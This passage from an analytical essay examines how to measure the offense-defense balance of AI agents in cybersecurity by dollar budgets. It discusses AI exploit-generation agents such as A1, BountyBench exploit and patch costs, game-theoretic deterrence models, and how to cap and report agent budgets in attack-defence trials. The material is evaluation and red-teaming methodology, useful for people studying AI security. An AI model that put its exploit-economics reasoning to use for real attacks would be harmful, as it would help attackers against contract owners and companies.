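Equal dollars isolate the effect of money only if little else differs. Kassianik and colleagues' comparison doesn't meet this condition because they used unrelated tasks for attack and defence.

Even once the budgets are set, "advantage" can mean several things. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists some of them, including the incentive to attack, the extent of damage and the difficulty of the work. It also questions how useful it is to decide which side the balance favours, since the goal is to push it towards defence either way. That is reasonable advice for policy, but checking whether a policy has moved the balance still requires a consistent way to measure it.

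### Equal costs and a tenfold gap in revenue

*AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation* (Gervais and Zhou, 2025) argues that AI may favour attackers even when both sides have the same tools at the same price. The paper's system, A1, gives a language model six tools, such as one that reads a smart contract's code and one that tests an exploit on a copy of the blockchain. Gervais and Zhou ran six models twice each on 36 past attacks, for a total of $335. The best model, OpenAI's o3-pro, produced a working exploit in 54% of runs and cost an average of $3.59 a run.

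In the January 2026 revision of their paper, they then imagine an attacker and a defender who both use A1 to scan every new contract. A scan costs each of them $3 (c), and each has an even chance of finding a flaw first. One contract in a thousand has an exploitable flaw, so the incidence rate r is 0.1%. An attacker who wins the race takes the full value of the exploit, V. A defender who wins reports the flaw and collects a bug bounty, which is a share b of that value, usually 10%. The expected profits per scan are

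> attacker: rV/2 − c
>
> defender: rbV/2 − c

Setting each to zero gives break-even values of 2c/r, or $6,000, for the attacker and 2c/(br), or $60,000, for the defender. If only one contract in 100,000 has a flaw, these values rise to $600,000 and $6 million, and the gap is still tenfold.

The gap comes entirely from b. Both sides pay the same price for the same scan and win equally often, so a trial with equal dollars would end in a tie. But the defender in the formula is a bounty hunter, who loses nothing if the theft goes ahead. An owner who would lose the full value V gains V by winning the race, and so breaks even at the same point as the attacker. The table applies this to contracts with an exploit value of $30,000.

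| Who pays for the scan | Gain from finding the flaw first | Expected profit per scan | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | $30,000 | $12 | $6,000 |
| Bounty hunter paid 10% | $3,000 | −$1.50 | $60,000 |
| Owner who would lose everything | $30,000 | $12 | $6,000 |
| The same owner, scanning before launch | $30,000 | $27 | $3,000 |

The last row has no race because the contract isn't public yet, and the owner breaks even at half the attacker's value. Gervais and Zhou conclude that restoring the balance would require bounties close to the full value of the exploit, or a tenfold cut in defenders' costs. Judging by the table, having owners pay for the scans would be a cheaper remedy. An owner could hire the bounty hunter for $3 a contract and still expect a net gain.

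That remedy is weaker when the money belongs to a contract's users, because the developers may lose little but their reputation. Attackers also don't keep everything they steal. If laundering and other expenses took half of V, an attacker would break even at $12,000.

Some of the inputs are doubtful, but correcting them leaves the bounty hunter's break-even value at ten times the attacker's. Gervais and Zhou describe $3 as the 95th percentile of o3-pro's costs, yet its average was $3.59. Using the average raises the break-even values to $7,180 for the attacker and $71,800 for the bounty hunter. The race formula also leaves out the agent's success rate, which their profit formula for a single defender includes. If each scan finds a flaw 54% of the time, the attacker's break-even value at $3 a scan is about $7,600 when the two sides fail independently and $11,100 when they fail on the same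 contracts. The bounty hunter's rises in proportion. The incidence rate seems plausible, since the SCONE-bench scan produced exploits for about 0.07% of contracts, though those exploits were worth only $1,847 on average.

The even chance of winning matters more, because it requires both sides to start at the same moment. To estimate the effect of a delay, Gervais and Zhou compared A1's running times with how long 19 real flaws had been open before attackers used them. They estimate that o3-pro had a 46.5% chance of producing an exploit before the real attacker if it started at once, and a 21% chance if it started a week late. (Their abstract gives a fall from 86–89% to 6–21%, but the 86–89% range leaves out the chance that the agent finds no exploit.) An owner who started late and won only one race in four would break even at $12,000.

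Gervais and Zhou point out that one $100,000 theft would pay for 33,000 more scans, while the bounty for the same flaw would pay for 3,300. This tenfold gap is evidence about how much each side would realistically spend. If each side spends what it earns, attackers will soon be scanning far more contracts than bounty hunters, even though a dollar buys both the same number of scans.

### What BountyBench's dollars measure

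BountyBench also assigns dollar amounts to both attack and defence, but these mostly measure the value of finished work. Zhang and colleagues asked eight agents to detect, exploit and patch each of the benchmark's 40 flaws, with up to three attempts at each task. They credited each agent with the disclosure bounty for every flaw it detected and the repair bounty for every flaw it patched. They also estimated the cost of running the agents. In the table, the cost per success is an agent's total cost for all 40 tasks of a given type divided by the number it completed.

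| Agent | Exploits | Bill | Cost per exploit | Patches | Bill | Cost per patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 57.5% | $39.87 | $1.73 | 87.5% | $82.19 | $2.35 |
| Codex CLI, o3-high | 47.5% | $33.69 | $1.77 | 90.0% | $44.76 | $1.24 |
| Codex CLI, o4-mini | 32.5% | $15.21 | $1.17 | 90.0% | $20.99 | $0.58 |
| Custom agent, o3-high | 37.5% | $195.89 | $13.06 | 35.0% | $297.97 | $21.28 |
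| Custom agent, GPT-4.1 | 55.0% | $5.49 | $0.25 | 50.0% | $29.08 | $1.45 |
| Custom agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.0% | $10.46 | $0.65 | 45.0% | $36.77 | $2.04 |
| Custom agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.5% | $63.18 | $2.34 | 60.0% | $66.30 | $2.76 |
| Custom agent, DeepSeek-R1 | 37.5% | $20.06 | $1.34 | 50.0% | $45.87 | $2.29 |

Five of the eight agents patched more flaws than they exploited, but all eight spent more on patching, and for six of them an exploit cost less than a patch. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, defence leads on success rate but attack leads on cost. The same is true of Claude Code, but the evidence is weaker because Zhang and colleagues had only total bills for the three coding agents and divided them among the tasks in roughly the proportions they saw with the custom agents.

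Detection was much harder, and two agents found no flaws. The most successful agent, Codex CLI with o3-high, found flaws in five of the 40 detect tasks for $123, or about $25 per successful task.

The bounty figures are far larger. The eight agents together completed patch tasks worth $69,508 for $624 in model use, and detect tasks worth $9,700 for $1,175. These totals count a flaw once for each agent that patched or detected it. Counting each bounty once leaves $14,794 for patches and $5,825 for detection. The patch total is higher because the agents patched many more flaws than they detected, even though the average bounty for a fix was about a quarter of the bounty for disclosure.

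None of these sums is a budget, because an agent may spend 50 cents to earn a $1,000 bounty or spend $50 and earn nothing. The bounty totals also can't show which side profits more, because Zhang and colleagues counted the defender's income and expenses but only the attacker's expenses, giving successful exploits no dollar value. The patch costs also leave out the work of satisfying the software's maintainers. At the rates used earlier, two hours of review would add $200 to a $2 patch.

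Ali and Hicks (2026), in *On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations*, object that BountyBench assumes a bounty matches both what a real attacker would gain and what the organisation would lose. The objection is a little unfair, since Zhang and colleagues say their totals don't capture the harm from exploits, but it is a good reason not to use the totals to measure attackers' gains or organisations' losses. Multiplying bounties by ten, in line with the 10% share in the A1 model, wouldn't solve the problem, because the two amounts can differ widely. The flaw in Lunary, for example, let one user delete another's project, which could hurt the victim badly without earning the attacker anything.

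### How the balance shifts as both sides spend more

Which side has the advantage at equal dollars can also depend on how much each side spends. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) uses a function F(A, D) for the success an attacker can expect from investing A against a defender who invests D, and defines two measures of the balance. "Success-from-a-ratio" is the attacker's expected success when the defender invests a fixed multiple of the attacker's investment. At equal dollars, that multiple is one. "Ratio-for-success" is the defender's investment divided by the least the attacker must invest to reach a chosen level of success. Both measures can change as investments grow.

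Their cyber example concerns zero days, flaws that an attacker has found and the defender hasn't. They assume that a system has a fixed number of flaws and that nobody adds new ones. Each side finds flaws in proportion to its effort until it has found them all, and which flaws one side finds has no bearing on which the other finds. A flaw that both sides find is useless to the attacker, because the defender fixes it. Then

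> expected zero days = flaws the attacker finds × share of flaws the defender misses

The table works this out for a system with ten flaws, assuming that finding one costs either side $1,000.

| Defender spends | Zero days if the attacker spends the same | Attacker spending needed for one zero day | Defender dollars per attacker dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.9 | $1,111 | 0.9 |
| $3,000 | 2.1 | $1,429 | 2.1 |
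| $5,000 | 2.5 | $2,000 | 2.5 |
| $8,000 | 1.6 | $5,000 | 1.6 |
| $10,000 | 0 | No amount is enough | None |

When both sides spend little, they rarely find the same flaws, so more spending by both gives the attacker more zero days. Past $5,000, the defender finds most of the flaws, and further spending by both leaves the attacker with fewer zero days. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where a defender with enough troops can cover the whole border. They don't expect it in every kind of conflict. In missile attacks on a ship, for example, more missiles on both sides would probably keep helping the attacker.

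*Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Breunig, 2026) proposes a simpler rule: to harden a system, defenders must spend more tokens discovering exploits than attackers will spend using them. Breunig was responding to AISI's finding that Claude Mythos Preview got further with more tokens. Willison (2026) notes that the rule creates a strong incentive to spend as much as possible on security reviews. In the zero-day model, though, outspending the attacker is neither sufficient nor necessary. A defender who spends $8,000 against an attacker's $5,000 still leaves one zero day on average, while a defender who spends $10,000 is safe from an attacker with $1 million.

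Defenders get the results at the favourable end of the table only if they pay for them. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes this point about organisations that lag behind in security. If the defender's budget stays at $3,000 while the attacker's grows from $3,000 to $10,000, the expected number of zero days rises from 2.1 to 7.

The assumptions are also generous to defenders in that a repair takes effect as soon as the defender finds the flaw, whereas many real organisations take months to install one. They are harsh on defenders in another respect, because two sides that use the same AI model may well find the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this overlap helps the defender, and if it were complete, an attacker who spent no more than the defender would never get a zero day.

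The fixed number of flaws matters most in the long run. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) prove a related result about AI systems attacked with malicious prompts. The defender will eventually block every attack if the set of possible attacks is finite, every open attack always has some minimum chance of being discovered, and no repair is ever lost. If the set keeps growing, the defender can still eventually block any particular attack, but there may always be another one open. A company that keeps releasing new code could be in that position and would then never reach the bottom row of the table.

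### Attackers who respond to the defence

Testers usually set both budgets in advance, but a real attacker can look at the defences before deciding whether to attack and how much to spend. Majumdar and Chavan model this as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits first and the other responds. The defender chooses how quickly to discover flaws and to repair the system after a break-in. The attacker sees both choices and decides how hard to search for a flaw. If the attacker finds it before the defender does, the attacker benefits until the defender repairs the system.

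A little effort is worthwhile for the attacker only if the expected benefit exceeds its cost. Faster discovery lowers the chance of getting in, and faster repair shortens the time inside, so the two multiply. The attacker gives up when

> discovery rate × repair rate ≥ value of access per unit of time × search productivity ÷ cost of effort

Call the right-hand side the threshold. Below it, the chance of a break-in is

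> 1 − √(discovery rate × repair rate ÷ threshold)

The next table uses one of the paper's examples, in arbitrary units of money. The threshold is 4, and both rates start at 1. Raising the discovery rate by one costs 1.5, raising the repair rate by one costs 2, and each unit of time an intruder spends inside costs the defender 8.

| Defender's choice | Extra defence spending | Attacker's spending | Chance of a break-in | Defender's spending plus expected loss |
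|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing | 0 | 1.00 | 50% | 4.00 |
| Minimise the total cost | 1.40 | 0.54 | 33% | 3.03 |
| Deter the attacker completely | 3.43 | 0 | 0% | 3.43 |

This defender could deter all attacks but does better by accepting a one-in-three chance of a break-in. Complete deterrence would be its best choice only if the price of discovery fell to 1 or below, or the price of repair to 0.25 or below. In general, complete deterrence becomes more attractive as the defender's potential loss grows and as attacking becomes more expensive.

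No single attacker budget is realistic, because the attacker's spending (third column) falls from 1 to 0.54 to nothing as the defence improves. If testers recorded what attackers spend on poorly defended companies and gave an attacking agent that amount against a much stronger defence, they would be testing an attack that a rational attacker might never attempt. Conversely, an observer who saw no spending by attackers in the bottom row might conclude that the defence budget was wasted, when it was the reason they stayed away.

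Better defences don't always reduce the attacker's spending. In Majumdar and Chavan's model, an attacker may at first search harder when discovery improves, to stay in the race, although the chance of a break-in never rises. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models another way this can happen, in which an attacker's AI both strengthens attacks and wears down existing defences. A defender who has installed more gives the AI more to wear down, so additional defence spending can increase the return on the attacker's AI.

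The reliability of these results depends mostly on what attackers can see. In the Stackelberg model, attackers are deterred only if they know how quickly the defender finds and repairs flaws, and outsiders can rarely observe either. Majumdar and Chavan also chose their numbers to illustrate the model rather than fitting them to attack data. The model is therefore better evidence that the defence affects attackers' budgets than of how large the effect is.

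### Who counts as one attacker or one defender

All these comparisons need a rule for whose spending to add up. Suppose an attacker spends $10,000 developing an exploit and then $10 using it on each of 1,000 companies, and each company spends $100 on defence.

| Comparison | Defenders' dollars | Attacker's dollars | Defender dollars per attacker dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the companies together | $100,000 | $20,000 | 5 |
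| One company and its share of the attack | $100 | $20 | 5 |
| One company and the full cost of attacking it alone | $100 | $10,010 | 0.01 |

The attacker and the companies are the same in every row, but the defenders outspend the attacker five to one in the first two rows, while the attacker outspends them 100 to one in the last. The last row applies to an attacker who wants to break into one particular company and has to develop the exploit for that purpose. The first two apply to a criminal who will take any victim. A trial that gives one attacking agent and one defending agent $100 each doesn't match any of the three rows.

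Garfinkel and Dafoe treat everyone with an interest in patching a program as one defender. That makes sense for popular software, where one fix can serve all users, but it can hide who is exposed. The group may spend enough to find nearly every flaw while some members install none of the fixes.

A single company may also face many attackers. If each of 50 attackers spends $200 and has a 2% chance of getting in, and their chances are independent, at least one succeeds 64% of the time. In a trial against one attacker with $200, the measured risk would be 2%. Giving one attacker the combined $10,000 might not produce the 64% either, because that attacker may keep pursuing a mistake that 50 separate attackers wouldn't all make.

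Extra attackers also change the A1 race. If nine attackers and one owner scan each contract at the same speed, each wins one race in ten, and the break-even value for all of them rises from $6,000 to $30,000. A bounty hunter in the owner's place would break even at $300,000. An owner who scans before launch still breaks even at $3,000, however many attackers there are.

### The ratio of defender to attacker dollars

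Besides who wins at equal dollars, a trial could report how many dollars a defender needs for each dollar the attacker spends to hold attack success at a set level, such as 10%. This is Garfinkel and Dafoe's ratio-for-success, measured in money. Testers would fix the defender's budget, raise the attacker's until 10% of attacks succeed, and divide the defender's budget by the attacker's. A higher ratio means that attack is easier.

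The ratio would probably change with spending, so testers would need to measure it at several spending levels. They might get results like these invented ones.

| Defender's budget | Attacker's budget at which 10% of attacks succeed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $50 | 2 |
| $1,000 | $250 | 4 |
| $10,000 | $10,000 | 1 |

If each side spends $1,000, the attacker has four times what it needs for 10% of attacks to succeed, so more than 10% would. A company that spends $1,000 against attackers who spend $100 is spending 10 times as much as they are, well above the required four times, and can expect fewer than 10% of attacks to succeed. If the attackers start spending $500, the company is spending only twice as much and can no longer expect to stay below 10%. People don't have to agree on what attackers really spend before running the trial, because readers can compare the results with whatever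 estimate they trust.

The ratio can also measure net advantage. Suppose that, at a defence budget of $1,000, it was 4 before AI and is 6 with AI on both sides. The attacker now needs about $167 instead of $250. Attackers have gained at that level of spending, even if companies respond by spending more and suffer fewer break-ins.

The choice of 10% is arbitrary, and a different level could reverse a comparison. One defence might stop nearly all cheap attacks but fail against an expensive one, while another lets some cheap attacks through but does little worse against expensive ones. There may also be no exact ratio to report. If no budget the testers can afford gets the attacker to 10%, they can say only that the ratio is below a certain number.

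A ratio also leaves out what the defender has at stake and can afford. A bank might be willing to pay $4 to offset each dollar an attacker spends, while a volunteer project couldn't pay $1. The ratio also omits how much damage a successful attack does and how many attackers there are. If 20 independent attackers each have a 10% chance of getting in, there is an 88% chance that at least one succeeds. Because the testers choose the attacker's budget, the ratio can't show whether a real attacker would spend that much, spend more, or look for an easier target.

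## How to set and report dollar budgets for a trial

Testers can set dollar budgets for a trial in seven steps, shown here for an invented case in which a criminal group tries to steal a company's customer database.

### From two organisations to two budgets

1. Name the attacker and the defender. Here the attacker is a small criminal group that pays list prices, and the defender is the company that owns the database. "Attackers" in general is too vague, since RAND's limits for an amateur and a top state agency differ by a factor of a million.
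2. Fix the asset, the period and the number of targets. The group wants one database, the contest covers 30 days, and the group attacks only this company. If it planned to reuse its tools on 50 companies, each contest should include only a fiftieth of the cost of developing them.
3. Estimate each side's total spending as a range. Suppose the group would spend between $3,000 and $30,000 on the attack, and the company would spend between $5,000 and $20,000 on protecting the database that month. The testers start with $10,000 each.
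4. Split each total among people, models and tools. The attacker pays an operator for 20 hours at $100 an hour and has $8,000 left for models. The defender pays an analyst for 50 hours at $100 an hour and has $5,000 left. For simplicity, neither side buys anything else.
5. Convert the model share into runs. At $80 a run, the attacker can afford 100 runs. The defender spends $1,000 on 20 runs that look for weaknesses beforehand, and $4,000 on monitoring, which is $5.56 an hour for 30 days.
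6. Enforce both budgets and keep the logs.
7. Repeat the contest at several ratios of attacker to defender spending. The ranges in step 3 put the attacker's spending between 0.15 and 6 times the defender's, so ratios of 1:10, 1:1 and 10:1 cover them.

The defender's hourly rate matters if the testers simulate only part of the month. If all the attacking runs take place on one day, the defender should have only that day's $133 for monitoring. Giving it the full month's $4,000 would be 30 times too much.

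### Finding where attack success crosses 50%

A campaign is all the runs that one attacker's budget pays for, and it succeeds if any run gets the database. The testers keep the defender's budget at $10,000 and run 20 campaigns at each ratio, with a fresh copy of the network for each campaign. The attacker always spends 20% of its budget on the operator. The results might look like this.

| Attacker to defender | Attacker's budget | Operator hours | Runs | Successful campaigns | 95% interval |
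|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:10 | $1,000 | 2 | 10 | 3 of 20 (15%) | 5% to 36% |
| 1:1 | $10,000 | 20 | 100 | 8 of 20 (40%) | 22% to 61% |
| 10:1 | $100,000 | 200 | 1,000 | 16 of 20 (80%) | 58% to 92% |

Attack success passes 50% somewhere between the last two rows. If it rises steadily with the logarithm of the attacker's budget, the crossing is at

> $10,000 × 10^((50 − 40) ÷ (80 − 40)) ≈ $17,800

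The attacker therefore needs about $1.80 for each dollar the defender spends. That figure is rough, because the uncertainty in the 1:1 result alone could put the crossing between about $6,000 and $30,000.

The same interpolation gives success rates of 27% at $3,000 and 59% at $30,000, the two ends of the estimate for this group. The company may find those figures more useful than the crossing, since they cover the range its attacker might spend.

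The fixed 20% share for the operator is also an assumption. If preparing an attack takes 20 hours regardless of its size, a group with $1,000 can't afford the preparation, and one with $100,000 can pay for 1,225 runs instead of 1,000.

Trials at realistic budgets are expensive. Running the models in these 60 campaigns would cost up to $2.1 million, including $1.7 million for the 10:1 campaigns. For comparison, Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that 21,730 agent runs across nine benchmarks cost $40,000, or $1.84 a run.

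The testers can save money by ending each campaign at its first success and by choosing budgets close to the crossing. They would learn more about the crossing from 20 campaigns with an $18,000 attacker than from 20 with a $100,000 attacker, for less than a quarter of the model bill. AISI's open-source tool, optstop, is based on a similar idea. It continues testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough.

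### Stopping an agent at its budget

A live cap stops an agent while it is working. In Inspect, AISI's testing software, testers load a file of model prices and set a dollar limit. They can nest limits, for example by putting an $8,000 limit on a campaign and an $80 limit on each run within it. Inspect still scores a run that reaches its limit, so an attacker that obtained the database before the cutoff can still get credit. Runs that end early leave money for extra runs, so testers should enforce the $8,000 total rather than stop at 100 runs.

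According to AISI's *Changelog* (2026), Inspect has since October blocked new model calls once a run reaches its limit. A call that starts below the limit can still push the run over it. With an $80 limit, a call that starts at $79.90 and reads 200,000 new tokens at $10 per million brings the total to at least $81.90.

Two other changes that month affected how Inspect calculates the total. It now uses the rate of the model that answered, which can differ from the one requested, for instance when a provider passes a refused request to another model. AISI also fixed an undercount that occurred when one call led to several billed requests. Trials run before and after these changes may therefore have allowed different amounts of spending under the same cap.

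Some spending doesn't count towards the cap. Inspect calculates costs from tokens, so testers have to write their own limits for paid tools and rented servers. It also exempts models that monitor an agent or approve its actions. That makes sense when the monitor is there to keep the experiment safe, but if testers used the exemption for the company's own monitoring, the defender would get $4,000 of model use for free.

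In long contests, a server restart can also let an agent overspend. According to Docker's documentation for its own agent software, budget counters return to zero when the server restarts, even if the agent resumes its old conversation. A defender with $5,000 for the month could spend up to $15,000 if the server restarted twice.

### Caps applied to a finished log

Testers can also let agents run with a large budget and work out afterwards what would have happened with a smaller one. Kassianik and colleagues obtained their 80-cent results this way. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues recorded how many tokens each run had used when it first reached its best score. They counted how many runs had succeeded within any given number of tokens, so one set of long runs gave a result for every smaller budget. They also used their logs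 to convert other people's limits into tokens. For example, a 250-turn limit on one set of programming tasks came to about 16 million tokens.

The method assumes that an agent with a small budget behaves like an agent with a large budget that is stopped early. In a note on measuring ability, METR (2026) points out that this holds only if the agent's behaviour depends on what has already happened and not on what it expects to happen later. People plan differently for a day's work than for a week's, and agents may too.

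Suppose the testers run only the $100,000 campaigns and use the logs to estimate what a $10,000 attacker would do. With money for 1,000 runs, the attacking agents use most of the first 100 to explore the network. By the time each campaign has spent $8,000 on models, only 5 of the 20 (25%) have succeeded, compared with 40% when the attacker planned for that amount. Using 25% in the formula moves the crossing from $17,800 to $28,500, so the defence looks 60% more expensive to beat than it is.

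Cutting the logs of the $100,000 campaigns at $8,000 of model use can also overstate what a $10,000 attacker could do. The operator may have spent 200 hours preparing before the first run. The cut removes the later runs but keeps all that preparation, which a $10,000 attacker couldn't afford.

### Whether the agent should know its budget

A live cap has the same weakness if the agent doesn't know about it, because the agent can't plan for it. METR recommends telling both people and agents their budget and how the test scores them, but says it is unclear how much difference this makes in practice.

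The best available comparison is from web research rather than hacking. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro agents answer hard questions by searching the web. Some agents saw a running count of their remaining tool calls.

| Calls allowed per tool | Agent sees its budget | Correct answers | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
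| 10 | No | 10.3% | 5.2 cents |
| 10 | Yes | 12.8% | 6.8 cents |
| 100 | No | 12.6% | 9.9 cents |

Agents that were told they had ten calls did about as well as agents that had 100 but weren't told. However, they spent 31% more than uninformed agents with the same ten-call limit, so part of the gain came from using more of the allowance. Along with the count, they were given advice on how to use the calls, which may also have helped.

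An agent that is told its budget may still be unable to plan around it. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) told two small models their total and remaining budget at every turn. The models still struggled to finish within budget until the researchers penalized overspending during training. Larger models also misjudge what they need. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five leading models throughout recorded runs how much more they would have to spend. All five underestimated more often than they overestimated. On runs that eventually failed, they usually still expected to succeed after 60% of the budget was gone.

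When Lin and colleagues stopped runs that the model itself had flagged as hopeless, they saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens in failed runs, and success rates fell by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. With the same savings, an attacker whose runs nearly all fail could afford roughly 140 to 280 runs on a budget that previously covered 100. The invented attacker might not benefit, because only about one in 200 of its runs succeeds (if the runs are independent), and stopping early might lose some of those successes. None of the study's tasks involved hacking, so testers would need to measure both effects on their own network.

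In most trials, the agents should know their total and remaining budgets, because their real counterparts would. An attacker using a stolen account is an exception, since it can't tell when the owner will notice. Testers can use the logs to estimate results for budgets between their chosen ratios, after checking at one ratio that the logs give about the same result as a live cap.

### Representing people in a trial without people

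The invented trial charges $7,000 for human work in each 1:1 campaign, and the testers must decide what the two sides get for it.

Hiring real operators and analysts is the most realistic choice, because they use judgement and make mistakes. Twenty 1:1 campaigns would take 1,400 hours and cost $140,000. An analyst who has already defended the network knows it better the second time, so the testers would want new people for each campaign, but differences in their skill would make the results noisier. The testers would also need to limit clock time, because Inspect's working-time limit normally doesn't count the time an analyst spends thinking.

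With a fixed delay, the software waits for a set time instead of asking a person. When the defending agent asks to isolate a machine, for example, the software waits 30 minutes, deducts $50 from the analyst's share and then isolates the machine. This captures the time that people take but not their judgement, so bad requests go through too. It also ignores queues. If ten requests arrive together, a single analyst would need five hours to finish them, but under a fixed delay all ten take effect after half an hour. The length of the delay can also decide the result. CrowdStrike found that criminals took 29 minutes on average to spread to a second machine, so a 30-minute delay could let an attacker spread when a 20-minute delay would have stopped it.

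A trial can charge the defender for each review without carrying it out. At $100 an hour, a 15-minute review costs $25, so the defender's 50 hours cover 200 reviews. However, these imaginary reviews take no time and don't catch anything. A flat charge also leaves out the cost of redoing bad work. METR describes a fuller method from GDPval, a test of AI on professional tasks. It counts the cost of producing the work, having an expert review it and having a person redo it when necessary. If one review in five leads to two hours of rework, the average cost is $25 + 0.2 × $200 = $65, and the defender can afford only about 77 reviews.

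A charge combined with a delay and a queue avoids some of these problems. The testers could also have real analysts judge a sample of requests, then set the software to reject requests at the same rates as the analysts.

None of this covers the attacker's operator, who in reality might choose targets, write instructions and rescue stuck agents. If the testers deduct $2,000 for 20 hours of the operator's time but give the attacking agent no help, the attacker pays for help it doesn't receive. The testers could instead sell the agent prepared hints, or a short consultation with a stronger model, at the price of the operator's time.

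### What to report

The table lists what readers need to check a dollar result or restate it later, with entries for the invented trial.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Currency and price date | US dollars, list prices on 1 December 2026 |
| Token log | New input, cached input and output for each call, with the model that answered and the version of the testing software |
| Runs | Every run, including failures and any that the testers discarded and repeated |
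| Budget rule | $80 per run and $8,000 per campaign at 1:1, enforced live, with the agent told both amounts |
| Actual spending | The total for each side, since agents may stop early or go slightly over |
| People | $100 an hour, charged by the review, with a 15-minute delay |
| Excluded costs | Building the agents, renting servers, laundering the proceeds |
| Result and uncertainty | 50% success at $17,800, plausibly between $6,000 and $30,000 |
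| Result in other units | 178 runs, 6.2 billion tokens, 1,250 agent hours and 36 operator hours |

The last row assumes that a run uses 35 million tokens and takes seven hours. Readers with different prices or wages can use it to recalculate the crossing.

The closest published example that includes the cost of people is about AI research rather than security. METR (2026) measured how much agents could speed up the training of a small language model, and at what budget people would start to outperform the agents for the same money. Each run could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including model calls and the processors for experiments. In most runs, the experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost. METR added error bands, rechecked the agents' results and listed human costs it had left out, such as background research.

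METR also showed how much its result depends on the assumed cost of human work. It assumed that people needed about $2,500 of labour, at $150 an hour, for each 1% improvement, and on that basis Claude Opus 4.8 matched people up to a budget of $3,300. That budget fell to $120 when the assumed human cost was $1,000, and rose to $14,400 when it was $10,000. An uncertainty range that covered only random variation in the agents' results would not have shown this.

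AISI reports tokens more thoroughly than money. McFadyen and colleagues state that their totals include input, output and reasoning tokens but exclude those used by grading models. They also reran any run in which a single model call took more than 90 minutes. That is reasonable for measuring ability, but anyone reporting dollars should state whether the total includes the abandoned runs. AISI has since begun evaluating leading models at several token budgets. It is also trying to define "minimum informative budgets", which are large enough that spending more would not show the model can solve harder tasks.

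In March, AISI asked evaluators to disclose their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time, and said only some did so. Security companies' reports are still uneven. Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, a set of challenges on real phones, databases and networks, fixes a time or token budget for each run and requires results to carry a date because the systems change.

A report can also publish many figures and still omit one that readers need. pwnkit's *Cost per Flag* (2026) gives results for an automated security-testing tool that solved 93 of 95 challenges. It lists token prices, a total bill of $483.75, and costs of 48 cents per run and $5.20 per flag. The cost per flag is correct, but at 48 cents per run, the total would pay for about 1,010 runs. The post describes one attempt per challenge with three retries, or at most 380 runs. The bill may cover repeated tests of the same challenges, but readers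 can't tell because the post doesn't give the number of runs.

None of these reports gives a budget for a defender, so they offer no model for pricing analysts' time or a month of monitoring.
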